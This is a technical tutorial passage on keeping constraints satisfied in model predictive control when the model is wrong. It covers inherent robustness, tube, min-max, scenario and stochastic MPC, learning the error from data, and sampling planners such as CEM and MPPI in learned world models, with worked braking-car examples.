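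## Keeping constraints satisfied when the model is wrong

The proof of recursive feasibility assumes that the system arrives exactly where the planner predicted. Suppose the car's brakes are 10% weaker than in the model and slow it by 1.8 m/s² instead of 2. At 14 m/s and 50 m from the wall, the planner predicts a stop in 49 m, so the start satisfies the terminal condition with 1 m to spare. The car actually needs $14^2/(2\times1.8)=54.4$ m and hits the wall at 4 m/s. One second into full braking, it is 36.9 m from the wall and still moving at 12.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed would take 37.2 m even at 2 m/s², so the planner has no feasible plan from then on.

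A planner that assumes a braking deceleration of 1.8 m/s² from the outset requires $v^2/3.6\le d$, which lowers the highest safe speed at 50 m from 14.1 to 13.4 m/s. The reduction is small, but the designer has to know that the brakes never deliver less than 1.8 m/s². The methods below differ mainly in what the designer must know about the error and how much the resulting margin reduces performance.

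### Where the error comes from

If a car's brakes are weaker than in the model, the model has a wrong parameter. The equation has the right form, but one number is off at every step, and the error in the predicted speed grows with how hard the car brakes. A gust of wind is an outside disturbance. It changes the next state whatever the planner does, and it may reverse direction a second later.

Measurement error makes the planner start from the wrong state. If the speedometer reads 14 m/s when the car is moving at 14.3 m/s, the car needs 51.1 m to stop, even with perfect brakes. A model may also leave out some of the dynamics, such as the time brake pressure takes to build up. A delay of 0.1 seconds adds 1.4 m to the stopping distance at 14 m/s, which is more than the car had to spare.

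Control theorists usually write the real system as

$$x^{+}=f\big(x,\kappa(x+e)\big)+w ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the MPC controller, $e$ is the measurement error and $w$ is whatever else the model gets wrong. Weak brakes fit this form too. For each second of full braking, $w$ is 0.2 m/s in speed and 0.1 m in distance, and it is zero when the car coasts. But a planner that knows only a bound on $w$ has lost the information that the error is the same at every step, so it can't learn the error from experience. Methods that estimate parameters keep that information.

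### Why small errors are often harmless

Many MPC controllers have no disturbance model at all and still work on real plants. The one-variable example from the previous section shows why. Its model is $x^{+}=x+u$ with inputs between −1 and 1, and near the target its controller applies $-0.6x$. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Beyond inherent robustness*, a report they revised in 2025, apply this controller to a system whose input has the wrong strength:

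$$x^{+}=x+(1+\theta)u .$$

Near the target, each step multiplies the state by $1-0.6(1+\theta)$. The state shrinks as long as this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means $-1<\theta<7/3$. An actuator that is 10% too weak leaves 46% of the state after each step instead of 40%, so the system still reaches its target, but a little later, because each new plan corrects what the last one left over. The car can't make up for weak brakes this way because it is already braking as hard as it can.

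If $\theta$ exceeds 7/3, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove. The state then never settles, but the input limit keeps it from growing without bound. If $\theta$ is below −1, the input pushes the state the wrong way and the state does grow without bound. The range of harmless errors is wide partly by luck. Kuntz and Rawlings point out that linear controllers without limits always tolerate some error in the input's strength, but with several inputs this tolerance can be arbitrarily small.

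An outside disturbance, by contrast, can keep the state from reaching the target. With $x^{+}=0.4x+w$ and $|w|\le0.1$, the state is only guaranteed to converge to within $0.1/0.6$, or about 0.17, of the target, and a constant disturbance of 0.1 holds it at that distance.

The general argument extends the stability proof. With an exact model, the best cost $V^*$ falls at each step by at least the stage cost. An error moves the next state, which can raise the cost of the shifted plan by some amount $\sigma(|w|)$ that shrinks to zero with the error:

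$$V^*(x^{+})\le V^*(x)-\ell\big(x,\kappa(x)\big)+\sigma(|w|) .$$

Far from the target, the stage cost exceeds $\sigma(|w|)$, so $V^*$ still falls. Close to the target, $V^*$ may not fall, so the state ends up in a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on the error. Control theorists call this property input-to-state stability, and they call an MPC controller inherently robust if it has the property without any disturbance model.

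The argument also needs the shifted plan to remain feasible. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) ensures this by defining the terminal set as all states with $V_f(x)\le\tau$ for some positive $\tau$. The terminal controller lowers $V_f$, so the shifted plan ends strictly inside the set, and a small enough error cannot move its end outside. The theorem covers disturbances and measurement errors together. It requires a continuous model, continuous costs and the usual terminal controller, and it allows hard limits on the inputs but not on the states before the end of the plan. Rawlings stresses that neither the optimal cost nor the controller has to be continuous. He also extends the result to discrete inputs, such as the gears of a car.

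The theorem guarantees that some positive error bound exists but doesn't give its size. A designer who needs to know whether the controller tolerates 10% weaker brakes has to find out another way.

### An example with no tolerance at all

Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004), in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*, presented controllers that are stable with an exact model and unstable under arbitrarily small disturbances. An earlier conference paper by the same four researchers, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), traces the problem to limits on the state, or to terminal constraints combined with a short horizon. Andrew Teel, one of the four, gave an example with a short horizon that is simple enough to follow by hand. The state has two components, the target is (0, 0), the input lies between −1 and 1, and

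$$x_1^{+}=(1-u)\,x_1,\qquad x_2^{+}=|x|\,u,\qquad |x|=\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}.$$

The planner looks two steps ahead, and its plan must end exactly at the target. If $x_1$ is not zero, the only plan that does so applies an input of 1 and then an input of 0. The first input sets $x_1$ to zero but sets $x_2$ to the distance $|x|$, and the second sets $x_2$ to zero. If $x_1$ is zero, the planner applies 0 and the system reaches the target in one step. With an exact model, the system therefore reaches the target within two steps from any state.

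Now suppose that a disturbance adds a small amount $\delta$ to $x_1$ at every step, and that the system starts at $(\delta,1)$. The planner applies 1 and expects to apply 0 next. But it finds $x_1=\delta$ instead of zero, and the only feasible plan from there starts with 1 again. The planner repeats its first input forever and never gets to the second. After $k$ steps,

$$x_2=\sqrt{1+k\delta^2} .$$

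With $\delta=0.01$, $x_2$ takes 30,000 steps to double. But $x_2$ never falls, however small $\delta$ is, and this matters more than the slow growth. Each of these planning problems is feasible, so the solver never reports a fault.

A longer horizon fixes the problem in this example. With three steps and a stage cost of $x_1^2+x_2^2+u^2$, the planner can apply almost 0, then 1, then 0. The first input removes nearly all of $x_2$ while $x_1$ is still tiny. This sequence has a lower total cost than one starting with 1 whenever $x_2$ is clearly larger than $x_1$. Under the same disturbance, the state then falls to within about $2.2\delta$ of the target and stays there.

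A controller that must end its plan at a single point can still be robust. In *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, Allan and Rawlings (2018) study the system from the previous section in which the input adds $u$ to $x_1$ and $u^3$ to $x_2$. With a three-step horizon, the cost of the best plan jumps as the state crosses the curve $x_2=x_1^3/9$. But the first input always takes the system to a state from which two more steps are enough to reach the target. For positive $x_1$, all such states have $x_2\ge x_1^3/4$. At $x_1=1$, $x_2$ is therefore at least 0.25, while the curve is at 0.11. A small disturbance can push the state across the curve only near the target, where the jump in cost is also small. Allan and Rawlings use this gap to prove that the controller is robust.

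### What the newer theorems leave out

Kuntz and Rawlings prove that the system can converge to the target itself, not just its neighbourhood, even when the model is wrong. Convergence is exponential if the costs are quadratic, the dynamics are differentiable, the terminal set and controller meet the standard conditions, and the error is small enough. The target must also remain a resting point whatever the parameter error. A car with weak brakes meets this condition because it stays parked on level ground, but a constant wind violates it by moving the system away from the target even when the input is zero. Kuntz and Rawlings' simulations of an upright pendulum cover wrong input strength, missing dynamics and the error from approximating continuous time by discrete steps.

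The differentiability condition excludes some systems that do fail. In one of the paper's examples, the next state is the square root of $|x+(1+\theta)u|$, with the sign of $x+(1+\theta)u$. Near the target the controller applies $u=-x$, which would be exactly right if $\theta=0$. Otherwise it leaves a remainder of size $|\theta x|$, which the square root enlarges. If the input is 1% too strong, a state of 0.0001 grows to 0.001 in size after one step and about 0.003 after two. Its size approaches 0.01, so the system stays near the target but never settles on it.

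*Inherently Robust Economic Model Predictive Control Without Dissipativity* (McAllister, 2024) covers controllers that optimise an objective such as profit, for which $V^*$ need not fall from step to step. It gives conditions on the terminal cost and terminal constraint that ensure the planner stays feasible under small disturbances and its economic performance degrades only slightly. Standard design methods can meet these conditions.

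These results do little to keep the car from hitting a wall. Kuntz and Rawlings leave out state constraints because, they say, MPC without a disturbance model cannot guarantee that it will stay feasible with them. Allan and colleagues soften the state constraints with exact penalties for the same reason. MPC with a linear model, linear constraints and a quadratic cost is more robust, since Grimm and colleagues showed that it stays stable under small disturbances. But stability concerns where the system settles, and the car also has to avoid the wall on the way there. To ensure that it does, the designer needs a bound on the error and a margin computed from it.

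### Tube MPC step by step

Take the system

$$x^{+}=x+u+w,\qquad |w|\le0.1,$$

where the state must stay between −1 and 1 and the input between −0.5 and 0.5. If the planner fixes a list of inputs in advance, the disturbances add up. After ten steps the real state can be 1.0 away from the predicted one, so the plan is safe only if it predicts a state of exactly zero at that point. No eleven-step plan is safe at all.

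These figures are far too pessimistic, because a real controller will see the disturbances and react. Tube MPC includes the reaction in the plan. It keeps a nominal state $z$, which follows the model without disturbances, and splits the input into a planned part $v$ and a correction:

$$z^{+}=z+v,\qquad u=v-0.5\,(x-z).$$

Subtracting the first equation from the real system gives the behaviour of the error $\epsilon=x-z$:

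$$\epsilon^{+}=0.5\,\epsilon+w .$$

If the error is at most 0.2, the next error is at most $0.5\times0.2+0.1=0.2$. An error that starts at zero therefore never exceeds 0.2, so the real state always stays inside the tube, a band extending 0.2 on either side of the nominal path.

The designer now tightens the limits. The nominal state must stay between −0.8 and 0.8 to keep the real state between −1 and 1. The correction never exceeds $0.5\times0.2=0.1$, so the planned input must stay between −0.4 and 0.4. The terminal set can be the whole range from −0.8 to 0.8, because the terminal controller $v=-0.5z$ respects the input limit and halves $z$ at each step.

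When the controller runs, it solves an ordinary MPC problem for $z$ with the tightened limits, applies the first planned input plus the correction, and advances $z$ by the model. In the run below, the disturbance is 0.1 at every step and the plan goes to zero as fast as the limits allow:

| Step | Nominal state $z$ | Planned input $v$ | Real state $x$ | Applied input $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
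| 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.075 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 | −0.0875 |

The real state approaches 0.2 and never passes it. No disturbance acts on $z$, so the earlier argument with the shifted plan still proves recursive feasibility for $z$, without any changes.

Many designs let the solver start the nominal path anywhere within 0.2 of the measured state. The old nominal path is still available, so the problem remains feasible, and the planner can take advantage of helpful disturbances.

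How the correction gain affects the margins depends on sensor accuracy. With exact measurements, a gain of 1 is better than 0.5 because it halves the tube to 0.1 and still uses only 0.1 of the input. If the measured state can be wrong by 0.1, the controller also reacts to sensor errors. A gain of 0.5 then gives a tube of 0.3 and needs 0.2 of the input, while a gain of 1 gives a tube of 0.2 and needs 0.3 of the input. The designer then has to choose between a larger range for the state and a larger range for the planned input.

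The calculation also shows when no margin is enough. With exact measurements and a gain of 0.5, a disturbance bound of 0.5 would give the tube a half-width of 1.0, and corrections would need the whole input range. The designer learns this before the system runs and can look for a stronger actuator or a way to reduce the disturbance.

In nonlinear systems, the model error often depends on the state and the input. A tube of fixed width has to cover the worst error in the operating range, so it is wider than necessary almost everywhere.

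### Worst cases, samples and distributions

Tube MPC commits in advance to one simple correction rule. Min-max MPC instead looks for the best response to the worst disturbance:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{w_0,\dots,w_{N-1}}\ \text{cost}(\pi,w)\quad\text{subject to the limits for every permitted } w ,$$

where the policy $\pi$ may choose a different input for each state that the system could reach. With a linear model and convex limits, checking the extreme disturbances is enough. In the example these are −0.1 and 0.1, which already makes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ disturbance sequences over ten steps. The planner has to choose 1,023 inputs, one for each branching point, where an ordinary planner chooses ten. Some designers avoid this by choosing a single list of inputs for all disturbances, but then they are back to an error of 1.0 after ten steps. Allan and colleagues cite a finding that min-max formulations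 are expensive to solve and often perform poorly. One cause of poor performance is that the planner optimises for the worst disturbance even on days when nothing like it happens.

In scenario MPC, the planner draws disturbance sequences at random and finds a plan that meets the limits for all of them. The designer needs only a way to sample the disturbances, not a formula for them. Suppose an engineer measures the brakes of 99 cars from a large fleet and plans for the weakest. A hundredth car from the same fleet is equally likely to hold any rank among the hundred, so its brakes are the weakest with probability 1/100.

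This figure is an average over possible samples. An engineer who happened to pick 99 cars with good brakes faces a higher risk without knowing it. To be 99.9% confident that at most 5% of cars have weaker brakes than the weakest one measured, the engineer needs $0.95^S\le0.001$, or at least $S=135$ cars. A plan with more free numbers can fit the sample more closely, so it needs more scenarios. For a convex problem with $n$ free numbers and $S$ scenarios, the average probability of violation is at most $n/(S+1)$. Ten free inputs and a 5% limit therefore require 199 scenarios.

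Stochastic MPC uses the probability distribution of the disturbance. Suppose that $w$ in the tube example is drawn independently at each step from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. With the same correction, the error $\epsilon$ settles to a standard deviation of $0.05/\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.058. To keep the probability of exceeding the upper limit at 5%, the planner tightens that limit from 1 to about 0.905. For a probability of 0.1%, it must tighten the limit to 0.82, which is nearly as tight as the limit for the hard tube in the earlier example.

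The 5% applies to each step separately. If the plan stays at its tightened limit for 100 steps, the state exceeds the real limit on five of them on average. A normal distribution also has no largest value, so a disturbance can eventually push the state to a point from which no feasible plan exists. The designer then has to soften the limits or provide a backup controller.

| Method | What the designer must know | What the method guarantees | Main drawback |
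|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | A bound on the error | The limits hold for every error within the bound | The fixed correction rule can make margins larger than necessary |
| Min-max over policies | A bound on the error | The same, with the lowest worst-case cost | The number of futures grows exponentially with the horizon |
| Scenario | Independent samples of the real disturbance | The plan breaks a limit with at most a chosen probability, unless the sample was unlucky | Low probabilities need many samples |
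| Stochastic | The distribution of the disturbance | Each limit holds with a chosen probability | Rare, large disturbances are the hardest part of the distribution to know |

For avoiding a wall, a bound is the natural choice if the designer can justify one. But none of the four guarantees covers a wet road that the designer left out of the bound, the samples or the distribution.

### Learning the brakes from data

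A bound that covers every car in every condition is wide, but data from the actual car can narrow it. Set-membership estimation does this by discarding values that are inconsistent with the measurements. Suppose the designer knows that the brakes' maximum deceleration is between 1.6 and 2.0 m/s² and that the measured drop in speed over a second is wrong by at most 0.1 m/s. At first the planner must use the lower value, 1.6 m/s², which gives a safe speed of 12.6 m/s at 50 m.

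During one second of full braking, the car measures a 1.85 m/s drop in speed. The true value must lie between 1.75 and 1.95, and the safe speed rises to 13.2 m/s. A second measurement of 1.88 rules out everything below 1.78, and the safe speed rises to 13.3. A third measurement of 1.73 lowers the upper end of the range to 1.83. This doesn't change the safe speed, which depends only on the weakest brakes still possible.

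The range can only shrink, so a plan that was safe for every value in the old range is safe for every value in the new one. Adaptive MPC uses this to keep recursive feasibility while it learns. If the next measurement were 1.5, no value would fit all the data, which would show that one of the planner's assumptions was false.

The method learns only from informative actions. If the car brakes at a tenth of full force, the same measurement error leaves the full braking strength uncertain by ±1 m/s², which is wider than the initial range. The calculation also assumes the brakes do not change. If they fade as they heat up, the designer has to widen the range at every step by the most they could fade in that step, or the planner will exclude the true value.

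Gaussian processes can estimate errors that vary with the state, such as brakes that weaken at high speed. A Gaussian process treats the unknown error as a random smooth function. From past errors $y$ at known conditions, it computes a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for the error at any new condition $q$:

$$\mu(q)=k(q)^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad s^2(q)=k(q,q)-k(q)^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}k(q).$$

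The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the errors at two conditions are related. The matrix $K$ contains the kernel's values for each pair of past conditions, the vector $k(q)$ contains its values between $q$ and each past condition, and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The planner corrects its prediction by $\mu(q)$ and adds a margin such as $2s(q)$.

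Suppose that the estimated braking deceleration stays at 1.8 m/s², with an initial standard deviation of 0.1 and measurement noise of 0.1. After 24 measurements under the same conditions, the standard deviation falls to $0.1/\sqrt{25}=0.02$. With a margin of two standard deviations, the planner assumes a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² before the measurements and 1.76 after them, so the safe speed rises from 12.6 to 13.3 m/s. Under conditions unlike any in the data, $k(q)$ is close to zero, so the standard deviation stays near 0.1. The margin therefore narrows only under conditions similar to those the car has already driven in.

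### Why a probable bound is not a hard one

A planner can use the Gaussian process's margin in the same formulas as the tube's, but the margin doesn't support the same guarantee. A band of 1.96 standard deviations covers the error at one given condition with probability 95%, but a ten-step plan needs the band to hold at all ten steps. To keep the total risk at 5% without further assumptions, the designer has to allow 0.5% per step, which widens the band to 2.81 standard deviations. The planner also chooses its conditions by optimisation, which selects plans the model predicts will do well, including those for which the prediction is wrong. A sound bound therefore has to hold over all conditions at once, which requires a still wider band.

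Such bounds exist, but they depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. The designer must choose a suitable kernel and assume a limit on how irregular the true error can be. If the kernel assumes that grip changes smoothly along the road, measurements on dry asphalt at either end of a short patch of ice will produce a narrow uncertainty band across the ice.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the probability applies across cars rather than to each car's stops. If a band contains the whole error function with probability 99%, then for about one car in a hundred the band is wrong somewhere, and it stays wrong until new data correct it. If the mistake concerns braking from 13 m/s, that car may hit the wall every time it brakes from that speed.

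Set-membership bounds are also conditional, since they fail if a measurement error exceeds its assumed limit. If the limit is right, they hold for every car and every stop. A designer can combine this certainty with the benefit of a more flexible model by using two models in one planner. The constraints use a fixed braking deceleration of 1.6 m/s², and the objective uses the learned estimate to predict comfort and travel time. If the learned estimate is wrong, the ride is slower or rougher, but the stopping distance in the constraints stays the same.

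## Planning by random sampling in learned world models

A robot arm that moves a rope by camera has no equations for the rope and no formula for the distance between the rope and an obstacle. Engineers can instead train a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict the results of actions. Many world models predict in a compressed form. An encoder $E$ turns each image $o$ into a list of numbers $z=E(o)$, called the latent state, and a second network $f$ predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action:

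$$\hat z_{t+1}=f(z_t,a_t).$$

Training adjusts $f$ until its predictions lie close to the encodings of the images that actually followed. The individual numbers in $z$ have no physical meaning, so the designer usually needs another trained network to detect latent states that break a constraint.

Most planners for world models work by random sampling. They draw many action sequences, run each one through the learned model and move the plan towards the sequences with the lowest predicted cost. This method needs no derivatives, but the planner can apply a constraint only by scoring sequences it has already drawn. A large search also finds sequences whose predicted cost is low only because the model's predictions are wrong.

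### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) keeps a normal distribution for the action at each step of the horizon, with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. In each round the planner draws $J$ action sequences from these distributions, predicts the total cost of each and keeps the $K$ cheapest, called the elites. It then refits the distributions to the set $\mathcal E$ of elites:

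$$\mu_t\leftarrow\frac1K\sum_{j\in\mathcal E}a_t^{(j)},\qquad \sigma_t^2\leftarrow\frac1K\sum_{j\in\mathcal E}\big(a_t^{(j)}-\mu_t\big)^2 .$$

After several rounds, the distributions have narrowed around a low-cost plan. The planner applies the plan's first action. To start the next search, it shifts the remaining means forward by one step and widens the spread again.

Planning by random sampling uses only the network's outputs. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) calls this very inefficient in practice, because the planner could use the network's gradients to determine which way to change each action.

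### Model predictive path integral control

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples around a current plan $u$, but it uses every sample instead of an elite group. Sample $k$ adds random noise to each planned action, $v_t^{(k)}=u_t+\epsilon_t^{(k)}$, and has a predicted total cost $S_k$. The new plan is a weighted average:

$$w_k=\frac{\exp\!\big(-(S_k-\rho)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(-(S_j-\rho)/\lambda\big)},\qquad u_t\leftarrow\sum_k w_k\,v_t^{(k)} .$$

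Here $\rho$ is the lowest cost among the samples. It cancels out of the weights and only prevents numerical problems, as *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. The temperature $\lambda$ controls how strongly the average favors low-cost samples. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the lowest-cost sample gets almost all the weight, while a very large $\lambda$ weights all samples almost equally. The averaged control sequence can be jerky, and *Robust Path Tracking for Vehicles via Continuous-Time Residual Learning* (2026) smooths it with a filter.

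The exponential form has a derivation. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, looked for the best probability distribution over whole action sequences $V$. They minimised the expected cost plus $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base distribution $p$, which measures how far a distribution departs from $p$. The solution is

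$$q^*(V)=\frac1\eta\,e^{-S(V)/\lambda}\,p(V),$$

where $\eta$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The planner can't draw from $q^*$ directly, so it looks for the closest normal distribution with a fixed spread. The mean of that distribution equals the mean of $q^*$, and the weighted average estimates it. If $p$ is not centred on the current plan, each weight needs a correction factor, which works like a cost on large inputs.

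Williams and colleagues used this method to drive a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track for more than 1,700 laps. A graphics processor ran the samples in parallel, and the planner updated its plan 40 times a second. The method needs no derivatives, so the cost function could jump at the edge of the track.

### Penalties, rejection and ranking

In the earlier example, the car is moving at 13 m/s, 50 m from the wall. It must brake at 0.77 m/s² or more during the next second to keep enough room to stop. Suppose a planner draws five values for this braking, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.8 m/s², and gives each a penalty equal to the speed lost, so milder braking has a lower penalty.

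A planner that uses rejection discards the unsafe values, 0.2 and 0.6. CEM with two elites then averages 0.9 and 1.3 to get 1.1, and MPPI with $\lambda=0.5$ also gets 1.1 from the three remaining values. A planner that uses a penalty keeps all five values. With a penalty of 0.5 for each unsafe value, the MPPI average falls to 0.66, and the car has about 0.8 m less room than it needs at the end of the second. A penalty of 1 raises the average to 0.85, which is safe.

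When every sampled sequence is unsafe, rejecting unsafe samples leaves nothing to average. A fixed penalty still produces a plan, but it adds the same amount to every cost, so it cancels out of the weights and the planner chooses as if there were no constraint. Ranking avoids this by placing every safe sequence ahead of every unsafe one and ordering the unsafe ones by how far they exceed the limit. The samplers tested in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) use this ranking. The planner in *LS3* (2021) uses large penalties, and when it finds no acceptable plan, it relaxes the constraint by lowering the threshold for membership of its learned safe set by a fifth and searches again.

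Averaging good samples can also produce a bad plan. If half of them pass a pole on the left and half on the right, their average drives into it. Younger's samplers check the average in the model and execute the best single sample if the average fails.

All three treatments depend on drawing safe sequences, which becomes harder as the horizon grows. Suppose each step of a random sequence is safe with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Over ten steps, one sequence in 1,024 is safe, and over twenty steps, about one in a million. A planner that draws 65,536 sequences finds 64 safe ones on average at ten steps, but at twenty steps it has a 6% chance of finding any.

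This calculation applies to a tightly constrained space. If each step is instead safe with probability 0.99, 82% of twenty-step sequences are safe. Later rounds also concentrate on regions where earlier rounds did well, so the share of safe sequences falls more slowly than the calculation implies. However, a sampler that finds no safe plan may have drawn too few samples, whereas a quadratic-program solver can establish that no safe plan exists.

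### How planning exploits model errors

Suppose a network predicts the car's stopping margin with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 m, and 1,000 candidate plans all have a true margin of zero. If the errors are independent, the plan with the highest predicted margin appears to have about 3.2 m to spare. With 65,536 candidates, it appears to have about 4.3 m. The bias comes from choosing the plan with the best prediction, and it grows as the search considers more plans.

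A worse weakness of real networks is that their errors are largest for actions that are rare in the recordings. Recordings of careful driving contain no hard turns at full speed, so a network trained on them may wrongly predict that such a turn is fast and safe. The planner will then choose the turn. Engineers call this model exploitation.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured the effect in a simulated maze. For each plan, they compared the final distance to the goal predicted by the world model with the distance reached when the plan was run in the simulator. Gradient-based planning steadily reduced the predicted distance but not the distance in the simulator. With CEM, the two distances stayed practically equal. They suggest that gradient steps lead into latent states unlike those in the training data,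 and that the network's cost surface contains false minima where the planner gets stuck.

Planners that sample can also overestimate returns. Younger compared predicted and actual returns for two planners that sample and two that use gradients. All four overestimated the return by about 2, with only small differences between them. Part of the overestimate in every planner comes from the function that estimates rewards beyond the horizon, which Younger had trained to predict good outcomes. The study also used smoother networks than usual, so its result does not contradict the maze experiment.

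### Ensembles, retraining and staying near the data

A designer can train several networks from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *A Simple Decentralized Cross-Entropy Method* (2022) plans with such an ensemble. Suppose five networks predict stopping margins of 6, 5, 7, −1 and 8 m for an aggressive plan, and between 1.8 and 2.2 m for a gentle one. The aggressive plan has the better average, 5 m against 2 m. Subtracting two standard deviations as a penalty lowers its score to −1.3 m and the gentle plan's to 1.7 m. The penalty doesn't help if all the networks make the same mistake, which can easily happen because they learned from the same recordings.

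Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the network itself. In one, they ran the planner's action sequences in the simulator, added the true outcomes to the training data and retrained. This did not improve the gradient planner, which suggests that more data alone is not enough. In the other, they shifted the recorded latent states and actions slightly in the direction that most increased the prediction error, and trained the network on the altered examples. The gradient planner then matched or beat CEM on a range of robot and navigation tasks in a tenth of the time. The experiments measured how well the planner reached its goals, not how often it broke constraints.

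A planner can also reject plans that leave the region covered by the recordings. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, fit an ellipsoid around held-out latent states and require planned states to stay inside it. When they tested this limit on a planner without error margins, the share of safe runs rose from 25% to 31% on a task with a cube, fell from 78% to 69% on a task with a rope, and stayed at 100% on a third task. The percentages imply 36 runs per task, so the changes amount to two more safe runs on the cube task and three fewer on the rope task.

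### Pessimism about the next latent state

Min-max MPC plans for the worst disturbance within a known bound. In a latent space the designer has no natural bound to use, because a small change in $z$ may correspond to something physically impossible. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, start from networks that predict a probability distribution for the next latent state. Their method considers every alternative distribution $f'$ within a set KL divergence of the prediction, provided that it puts little probability on latent states unlike the training data. It then computes a pessimistic safety value:

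$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\,\min_{f'}\ \mathbb E_{z'\sim f'}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

A trained classifier computes $\ell(z)$, which is positive for acceptable states and negative for failures. $V(z)$ is therefore positive only if some sequence of actions avoids failure under the worst plausible predictions. If an ordinary controller proposes an action with a value of zero or less, the robot takes the safest action instead.

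Seo and Bajcsy tested the method on a small simulated car that had to avoid a circular area. In one version, a hidden disturbance randomly reversed the steering. In the other, it pushed the car sideways or along its path. Because they knew the true dynamics, they could compute which states were really unsafe. They compared their method with a safety value based on average predictions and with one based on the worst of ten random predictions:

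| Disturbance | Prediction used | Unsafe states missed | Safe states rejected | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed steering | Average | 13.0% | 0.6% | 11.4% |
| Reversed steering | Worst of ten samples | 2.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Reversed steering | Worst plausible | 4.6% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Pushes | Average | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| Pushes | Worst of ten samples | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
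| Pushes | Worst plausible | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

Using the worst of ten samples led to fewer missed unsafe states but more false alarms. On a real robot arm, the pessimistic filter cut failures from 44% to 13%. The method searches for the worst case by training a second network as an opponent, but this network is not guaranteed to find it. The method also replaces the limits on plausible predictions with penalties during training.

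### A barrier constraint against equal-time sampling

Younger asked whether a solver that uses the constraint to direct its search would be safer than a sampler with the same computing time. In the two simulated test courses, a small robot drives to a series of goals among circular hazards. The second course also has vases that the robot must not touch. An episode ends at the first violation, and the robot learns only from recordings.

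The planner uses a control barrier function, a function $h$ that is non-negative on safe states and may fall only at a limited rate. A trained network predicts the distance to the nearest hazard from the latent state, and $h$ is this distance minus a safety margin. Each planned step must satisfy

$$h(z_{k+1})\ge0.95\,h(z_k),$$

so the robot can use up at most 5% of its remaining clearance per step. Younger solves this problem by successive convex programming (SCP), which works much like sequential quadratic programming. It accepts a new plan only if the actual improvement in the model is at least a quarter of the predicted one. To keep the linear approximation of the networks accurate, Younger used smooth ones and, in some versions, limited how fast their outputs could change with their inputs.

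SCP finds only local solutions, so Younger started it from either the result of a small MPPI search with 512 sequences per round or the previous plan, whichever scored better. The MPPI and CEM planners drew 65,536 sequences per round, 128 times as many, so that they would take about as long as the SCP planner. All the planners ran on the same layouts with the same world models.

In the main comparison of 240 paired episodes, SCP with a sampled start had a violation in 21% of episodes, against 25% for each sampler. The difference of nine episodes from MPPI and eight from CEM could easily be chance. SCP's advantage also disappeared when Younger included the world models with other smoothness limits. The table gives the difference in violation rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals, and a negative number means SCP had the lower rate.

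| World models | Pairs | SCP minus MPPI | SCP minus CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict smoothness limit | 240 | +1.7 (−4.0 to +7.3) | +3.8 (−1.7 to +9.2) |
| Looser limit (main comparison) | 240 | −3.8 (−9.0 to +1.5) | −3.3 (−8.4 to +1.7) |
| No limit | 240 | +1.7 (−3.8 to +7.1) | +1.7 (−3.6 to +7.0) |
| All six models | 720 | −0.1 (−2.8 to +2.5) | +0.7 (−2.2 to +3.5) |

The sampled start made a far larger difference. When SCP started only from its previous plan, it had a violation in 58% of episodes in the main comparison, and it was less safe on all six models. Extra samples did not make the samplers safer on the first course. With 128 times as many sequences, CEM's violation rate rose from 18% to 26% and MPPI's from 23% to 24%. This fits the account of model exploitation, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

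Between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came within one planning horizon after a plan failed the barrier check in the model. The robot carried out these plans because Younger's planners have no backup controller. A failed check is a useful warning but far from precise, since a violation followed about one in 30 plans that failed, compared with about one in 2,000 that passed.

Unlike a sampler, SCP can also show that no feasible plan lies near the current one. With large enough penalty weights, this is the case when SCP converges without meeting the barrier. On the second course, the share of steps where this happened rose from 0% without a safety margin to 26% with a margin of 0.5 m. Violations fell from 37% to 13% as the margin grew to 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m, where the planner often had no acceptable route between the hazards.

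Every planner was safer at longer horizons, even though a random sequence is less likely to stay safe over more steps. Younger trained a separate world model for each horizon, so the improvement may come from the models. SCP earned significantly higher rewards than samplers given equal time at 20 and 30 steps, but it took more than two seconds per decision. At 20 steps, samplers with only 512 sequences per round earned about as much as SCP and were much faster. The robot had only two controls, which favours sampling. Younger also trained only one model per setting.

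### Error margins from held-out data

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to set a margin for the next one, by the same ranking argument as scenario MPC. With $n$ past errors and a failure probability of $\alpha$, the margin is the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest past error. With 1,000 past errors and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 951st smallest.

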